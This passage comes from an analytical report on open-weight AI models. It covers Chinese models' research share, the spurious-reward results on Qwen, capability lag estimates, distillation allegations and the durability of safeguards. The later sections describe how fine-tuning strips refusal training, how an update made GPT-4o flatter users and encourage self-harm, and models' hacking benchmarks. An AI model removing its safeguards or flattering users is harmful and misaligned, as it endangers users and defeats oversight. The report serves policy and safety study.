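The study also covers research with language models in general, not just safety research. Medicine is the main topic of about one in eight single-family papers. Dunivin's tables sort papers by broad field, such as medicine or computer science, and don't separate safety or interpretability. Chinese models could well be more common in interpretability than in the full sample, because interpretability researchers need weights and can't use GPT. If they choose among open models the way other researchers do, the Chinese share would be about 60 percent overall and about a third (9.2 out of 27.7) for papers with no visible link to China.

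### Downloads and fine-tuned copies

Downloads from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights, are another measure of popularity. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, so that automated systems repeatedly fetching the same file would not distort the totals.

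Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads and US models had 15.8 percent. This was the first time China had been ahead. Over the whole period, however, US models had 27.5 percent and Chinese models had 6.3 percent.

Neither country's share of recent downloads is large, because more than half went to models uploaded by unaffiliated users or by international and online groups. Many of these uploads are other developers' models in a more convenient form. One group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of recent downloads, mostly for compressed versions that run on home computers. Downloads count toward whoever uploaded the file, so a volunteer's compressed copy of Qwen does not count as Chinese. The data also include models that make images, recognise speech or sort documents. Text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in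 2025.

A third measure is the share of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face that are built on a Chinese model. It was 63 percent in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Each upload counts separately, so someone who publishes 50 slightly different versions of Qwen is counted 50 times.

| Measure | Chinese share | Are closed models in the total? |
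|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | No |
| New fine-tuned models, September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Single-family papers, first half of 2026 | about 27% | Yes |
| Single-family papers that used an open-weight model, first half of 2026 | 60.5% | No |

The figures for papers and fine-tuned models are quite close when closed models are excluded. Quoting the 63 percent as the Chinese share of AI research would overstate that share, because it is more than double the figure for papers when closed models are included.

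Longpre and colleagues also found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to below 40 percent in 2025. They based this on the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Researchers therefore have more and better weights than they did in 2022, but are usually less able to find out what a model was trained on.

### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

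Hidden training data can make a finding on one model family look general when it isn't. The best example comes from research on mathematics.

Developers now commonly improve a model's reasoning by having it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A popular version of this, called GRPO, comes from DeepSeek. It gives each answer a score A, based on its reward r and the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

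A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with rewards that should not have worked. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. One reward went only to answers that matched a particular wrong answer. Another went to any answer that put something in the box for the final result. A third was decided by a coin flip, regardless of the answer. Correct and incorrect answers therefore got the same average score, so the model should have learned nothing.

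| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4 percent. Rewarding its answers by coin flip raised its score almost three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The false rewards almost never helped these models and sometimes made them worse. Shao's team also retested two training methods that others had recently proposed. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the other model families. Researchers who had tried either method only on Qwen would have had good reason to think it worked in general. Many were testing only on Qwen because it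 had become the usual choice for this kind of research.

### Why Qwen improved

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to solve problems by writing Python code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before the training, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These answers were correct much more often than those in plain language. After training with rewards assigned by coin flip, the model used code in as many as 95.6 percent of its answers.

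To test whether the habit mattered, they made each model begin its answers with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without further training, while that of a Llama model of similar size fell from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

Shao and colleagues attribute the model's shift towards code under random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. A token with a probability of 50 percent can rise by 10 percentage points, but a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise by only 0.2. Common habits therefore have more room to grow than rare ones, even if the rewards are random. When the researchers switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, though some runs still got better or worse by chance.

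Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a test released after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

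Qwen probably could not do this unless many of the problems were in its training data, which Alibaba has not published. Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable benefit. The researchers concluded that random rewards had mostly helped Qwen to recall memorised answers.

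Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. They also tested Qwen on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are newer than any of the models. Correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards there, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. On the 2024 competition, random rewards had added 10.2 points.

Some of the improvement may reflect artificially low starting scores rather than better mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than Qwen's official results or other standard evaluations. A model can score poorly because it formats its answers badly or because the researchers use unsuitable settings. If training mainly fixes these problems, a better prompt could have done the same. Wu and colleagues similarly found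 that much of Qwen's apparent gain brought it up to the score it could already reach without the usual chat format.

### The dispute since then

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They report that random rewards also improved some Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba model, so contamination can't fully explain the gains. They also calculate that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything useful by itself. They think random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. One of the six authors works for Alibaba, which has an interest in whether people think Qwen memorised the test, though this doesn't affect the argument itself. Chen, Li and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes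 made it worse.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the memorisation explanation and looks for evidence of it inside Qwen. It hypothesises that false rewards switch the model from working out an answer to retrieving a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But it finds agreement that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

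OLMo, a fully open model, allows a better experiment. The Allen Institute publishes copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of these copies on random and correct rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early copies learned almost nothing, even from correct rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. Random rewards began to produce large gains in some runs once OLMo had entered mid-training, when the developer switches from general web text to more carefully chosen material.

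To rule out Chen and colleagues' explanation, Mao and colleagues compared a copy of the model from just before mid-training with one from shortly after it began. They trained both on the same answers, with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Both copies had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so the difference must have come from the models themselves.

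Individual runs varied widely around these averages. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average across its 16 runs on the earlier copy's answers, but its best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent. This variation may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no *reliable* improvement on clean problems. Random rewards can help a model that has never seen the test, but anyone who runs the experiment only a few times may see a large gain, no change or a loss.

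Mao and colleagues also found that OLMo's response depended on how far its training had progressed, so "it works on Qwen but not on OLMo" is too simple. Two versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5 percent before the experiment reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards. Matching models by test score is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

The mechanism is still uncertain, but a large improvement in Qwen2.5-Math's score on an old test is very weak evidence that a training method works on other models. Newer Qwen models may behave differently.

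### Do safety findings carry over?

This research is about mathematics, but safety researchers use many of the same models. One encouraging result is that emergent misalignment appears in GPT-4o as well as in open models, so it isn't specific to one developer's training data.

The details carry over less well. Susceptibility varied widely among the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, so the percentage of bad answers from a fine-tuned Qwen is a poor estimate of the percentage from Claude or Gemini. The misaligned directions that Li and colleagues found differed even within one model. The three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir identified belong to one small Qwen model, and a researcher would have to search from scratch for their equivalents in other models.

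Outsiders can check whether a closed model shows the same behaviour, but not whether the same internal mechanism is responsible. This weakens the argument for openness, because the findings that most need open weights are about a model's internals, and only a closed model's developer can test premise 3 for those findings.

Methods are likely to carry over better than results. A sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen's activations can't be used to read Claude's, but Anthropic can train one on Claude in the same way. The same is true of the linear probes that Casademunt and colleagues tried on censored Qwen models. But a method that works on censored Chinese models may fail on a model that hides information for another reason, so developers would have to test it again on their own models.

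Premise 3 therefore holds for some findings but not others. Anyone who relies on it should name the finding and the other models on which researchers have reproduced that finding.

### Testing on more than one family

Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both recommend using several model families as a precaution. Wu and colleagues also advise using tests that can't have been in the training data. The families should be independent of each other. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for instance, started out as Qwen and Llama models, so comparing one of them with Qwen may do little to show whether a finding holds for a different family.

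The share of papers in Dunivin's sample that use more than one model family has already risen, from about 45 percent in 2023 to 64 percent in 2026. Many of these papers only compare models' scores, though, which is easier than repeating a whole experiment on each model. An experiment that requires fine-tuning or a new sparse autoencoder costs roughly three times as much on three models, which is affordable for models with 7 billion parameters but much less so for those with 200 billion.

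Fully open models are particularly useful as controls. If an effect appears in both Qwen and OLMo, researchers can look for its origin in OLMo's training data or checkpoints. OLMo's main drawback is that it is weaker than the leading open-weight models, so it may not show effects that appear only in very capable models.

Researchers can also add a deliberately useless treatment, like the placebo in a drug trial. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests random or incorrect rewards for this purpose. If a new training method does no better than random rewards, its reward probably isn't what improved the model. Safety researchers could similarly compare fine-tuning on harmful examples with fine-tuning on harmless ones of the same length. Rao and colleagues had to withdraw an apparent fix for misalignment after they matched the lengths of their examples.

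Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers as well. Critics could then rescore the answers without paying to repeat the training.

### If new Chinese weights stopped coming

Qwen's popularity doesn't show how much researchers depend on it. The Chinese government could restrict future releases, or companies could choose to stop releasing weights, but researchers would still have the weights they already downloaded.

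Most academic researchers would probably adapt. They mainly use small models, for which there are alternatives such as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and OLMo. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues. Researchers have also switched model families before. Among papers that used more than one family, the share using Llama fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share using Qwen rose to 62.1 percent.

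Switching would still make new results harder to compare with the large body of work on Qwen, and researchers would have to rebuild tools they had trained on its activations. They would also lose the convenient range of sizes in Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which lets them see how an effect changes as a model grows while most other things stay similar.

The loss would be more serious for research on the most capable open models. Mistral Large 4 and Meta's open version of Muse Spark could replace Kimi K3.1 Pro, but researchers would have far fewer models to choose from. Few researchers use the largest models now. Kimi appeared in only 0.1 percent of single-family papers in the first half of 2026, although Dunivin expects this to rise because publication lags behind new releases. If Western developers did not fill the gap, outside researchers would increasingly study models well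 behind the ones people used.

Without new Chinese models, researchers would also have fewer independent families to compare, since Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax come from five different companies. A finding on Llama and Gemma would be harder to check on other models of the same generation. Researchers worried about relying too much on Chinese models should therefore add other families to their experiments rather than simply replace Qwen with Llama.

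### From finding to use

Premise 4 is that developers and regulators use what researchers learn. For example, after Betley's team reported emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers studied it with sparse autoencoders. But Betley's team had used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could have learned about the effect even if nobody had published a model's weights. The example therefore supports outside research in general more than it supports open weights.

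The research on random rewards has closer links to the developers of open models. *Spurious Rewards* has several authors at the Allen Institute, which makes OLMo, and one of Chen's co-authors works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. People at both organisations therefore know about the problem, but this doesn't show that either has changed how it trains or tests its models.

The spread of GRPO is easier to trace, but it went from a developer to researchers, not the reverse. DeepSeek published the method, and Shao, Wu, Chen and their colleagues all used it in their experiments. This is good evidence that researchers benefit when developers are open, which is a different claim from premise 4.

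Better evidence would be a developer's report that named a finding made on open weights and described what the company changed because of it. A change to a safeguard or pre-release test would be stronger evidence than a citation. Closed developers publish little about how they train their models, so some may have used such findings without saying so.

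## How far open models lag behind closed ones

Findings from open models are more likely to hold for the strongest closed models if the two are similarly capable. The usual measure of the gap in ability is capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months.

### Calculating the lag

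Suppose an open model comes out on date D with a score of S, and the first closed model to score at least S came out on date T. Then:

lag = D − T

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.00. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored higher, at 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on this index.

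These scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so Gemini 3 Pro may not have been better. To account for this, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Epoch did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open model available each day, and found an average lag of four months. The average was six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's main score to be higher.

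A daily average of the lag also includes the wait between releases. If no better open model had come out by 28 May, Kimi K2.6's lag would have grown from 153 days to 191. Government testers usually report the lag as of the day a model is released, when it is shortest.

Epoch also found that open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the 8-point gap suggests a longer lag than four months.

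Another method is to draw one trend line through the best closed models and another through the best open ones, then measure the time between them. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method because it follows the longer trend and shows whether the gap is growing. But the lines can hide a real jump by a single model.

### The main estimates

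Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The newest figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

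| Estimate | Open models | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | About 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
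| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend. AISI's figures fell, while Epoch's general estimate rose by a month. CAISI's fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but part of that drop may come from a change of tests, because the GLM-5.2 assessment left out the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

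AISI's range also understates DeepSeek's lag. In a long simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the strongest closed model at hacking even then. V4 Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on that test.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups measured GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai released it in June 2026, and its lag behind closed models depended heavily on the test they used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

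| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

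AISI's 70 short tasks range from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. Its longest published test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it can't keep a long task going.

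DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the best US models according to the company's own results, but eight months behind according to CAISI's tests. Some of this disagreement is probably because developers can train for well-known public tests, deliberately or not. The scores below are from CAISI's evaluation.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
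| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and much worse on the others. Secrecy can't fully explain this gap, because the hacking test is also public. Hacking and porting software both require a model to work through many steps on its own, which may be where open models are weakest. The best models all score above 90 percent on the mathematics tests, so those tests are too easy to show differences between them.

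To combine these results, CAISI uses a method designed for school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

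CAISI isn't a neutral party. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Britain's AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, though this is only a partial check on CAISI's findings because the two institutes work together.

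*How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions from the Chinese developer by sending them to an outside hosting company, which may run the model badly. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running the models on its own cloud servers.

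Other test settings also affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI didn't use the prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so it compared GLM-5.2 with versions that ordinary customers can't use.

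Most of these tests also give every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. At advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro 71 times. Extra attempts help on tasks a model sometimes solves but are unlikely to help much on tasks well beyond it.

Finally, outsiders can't measure models that a company hasn't released. Epoch notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the true gap larger than the measured one. Open developers can also wait before publishing weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners, because of the model's hacking skills.

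### Kimi K3

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model seemed to have almost no lag behind closed models. Users of the Arena leaderboard preferred the web page code it wrote to code from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best US models. It also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week later and got a very different result. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of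 attack, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows an ability to attack small, badly protected systems.

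The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Still, in hacking, which votes on web page design don't measure, Kimi K3 was clearly the best open model they had tested and clearly well behind the leading models.

### Training compute and published methods

Chinese developers have come this close with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.22 to GPT-5's 150.00. DeepSeek V4 Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what GPT-4 needed in 2023.

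A developer that gets a similar score with a tenth of the compute must be using that compute more efficiently. Published methods that any laboratory can use, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, help with this. A company that trails the leaders can also skip many of the experiments that failed for them. But closed developers can read the same papers, so published methods narrow the gap only when they reveal something the leaders already knew.

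Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. American developers think copying also contributed a lot to these gains.

### How much distillation contributes

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek had distilled American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

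The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic later wrote to two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). In September, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. These totals may overlap.

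Anthropic says it identified Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax changed its approach within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. The evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from Anthropic's private records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI also says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

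Even if all the figures are right, they don't measure how much the models improved, and some exchanges may never have been used for training. If the average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would produce 200 billion tokens, split among several companies. That is only 2 percent of a 10-trillion-token initial training run, but it's a lot for later training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects blocking distillation to affect the smaller updates between major releases first, because they depend on later training.

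Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times, quotes people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot who say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have slowed both companies down. One said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If this is true, distillation had been speeding up their work. But the sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a controlled comparison showing how many months distillation saves.

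### Delays reported in November 2026

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times attributes the delay partly to defences against distillation. One source said that new US restrictions on computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Those restrictions took effect on 19 November and require a licence for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a typical rate for a large training run, 750 of them would take more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and newer flagships are much bigger.

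Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, and thought Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

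Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its Ascend chips, so they may adapt faster. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the combination of the chip rule and efforts to stop distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term.

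Chan expects the gap with US models to widen in the near term. If it does, the cause will be hard to identify, because the chip rule came just as distillation was becoming more difficult. The timing of the delays might help distinguish the two causes. Weak minor updates would suggest that harder distillation was responsible, while late flagship models would suggest a shortage of chips.

### The lag in the debate over release

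A short lag strengthens the research argument for open weights. If open models are four months behind, outside researchers can study a model about as capable as the best closed model of four months ago, with full access to its internals. If they are two years behind, they may not yet show some of the behaviour that worries people. GLM-5.2 was good enough for everyday research when it came out. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using it weeks later, because it was fast and nobody could change it while they were using it.

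The same short lag makes release riskier. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the same safeguards. Four to seven months isn't long for a hospital or a water company to replace old software. A longer lag gives them more time, but open models will still gain these abilities eventually unless their developers stop improving them or stop publishing them.

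Defenders of open weights therefore have trouble arguing both that open models are close enough to the frontier to be good research subjects and that they are too far behind to be dangerous. Critics face a similar problem if they call the models dangerously capable but too backward to teach researchers anything. Either side can avoid the problem by specifying which abilities it means, since researchers can study how models reason or deceive without needing models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in Chrome.

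Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general use but far behind it in hacking, about the best combination supporters of open weights could hope for. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, possibly to preserve that combination. Even so, Kimi K3 had already completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself.

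## Whether safeguards survive release

How long a safeguard lasts after release depends mostly on where the developer built it in. Leaving cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training may be one of the few safeguards that people can't easily disable after downloading the model.

| Where the safeguard is | What it does | What happens after download |
|---|---|---|
| Around a hosted model | The company monitors requests, bans accounts and filters out dangerous questions or answers | It disappears, unless the new holder installs something similar |
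| Trained into the weights | The model refuses harmful requests | It comes with the download, but further training can undo it |
| In the choice of training data | The model never learns certain facts or skills | It comes with the download, and an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks |

Developers of closed models usually combine several safeguards. A request that gets past the model's own refusals may still be blocked by a filter, and a customer who keeps trying may lose their account. Developers can also reverse a harmful update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

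Licences don't reliably prevent misuse once a model is released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone who holds the weights tries to remove it. To measure it, researchers attack a model themselves and record three things:

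- how much effort the attack took, in training steps, tokens, computing time or money
- how much harmful ability it recovered
- how much general ability the model kept

Developers and attackers both need a model to keep its general ability, so neither can use a defence or an attack that ruins that ability.

Suppose a model without the safeguard scores U on a test of dangerous knowledge, the protected model scores P, and the protected model scores A after an attack. The share of the ability that the attack recovered is then

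(A − P) / (U − P)

If U is 50 percent, P is 26 and A is 32, the attack recovered a quarter. That fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how much training the attack took. A training step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Recovering a quarter of an ability after ten steps is much worse for the defender than recovering it after 10,000.

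Refusal training holds up poorly after release. It mostly teaches a model when to withhold information, which stays in the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, testers usually undo such defences within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best defences last several hundred steps in independent tests, although their inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

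People can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't be persuaded to reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protection holds up against tampering. The researchers, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and, for the others, removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

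The researchers made a list of keywords and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. For the final stage of training, they also tried a milder filter that kept flagged documents if a small classifier classified them as harmless. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

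To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together.

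On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but they matched the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge and common sense. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. One of these methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid this protection but had no effect on the filtered models.

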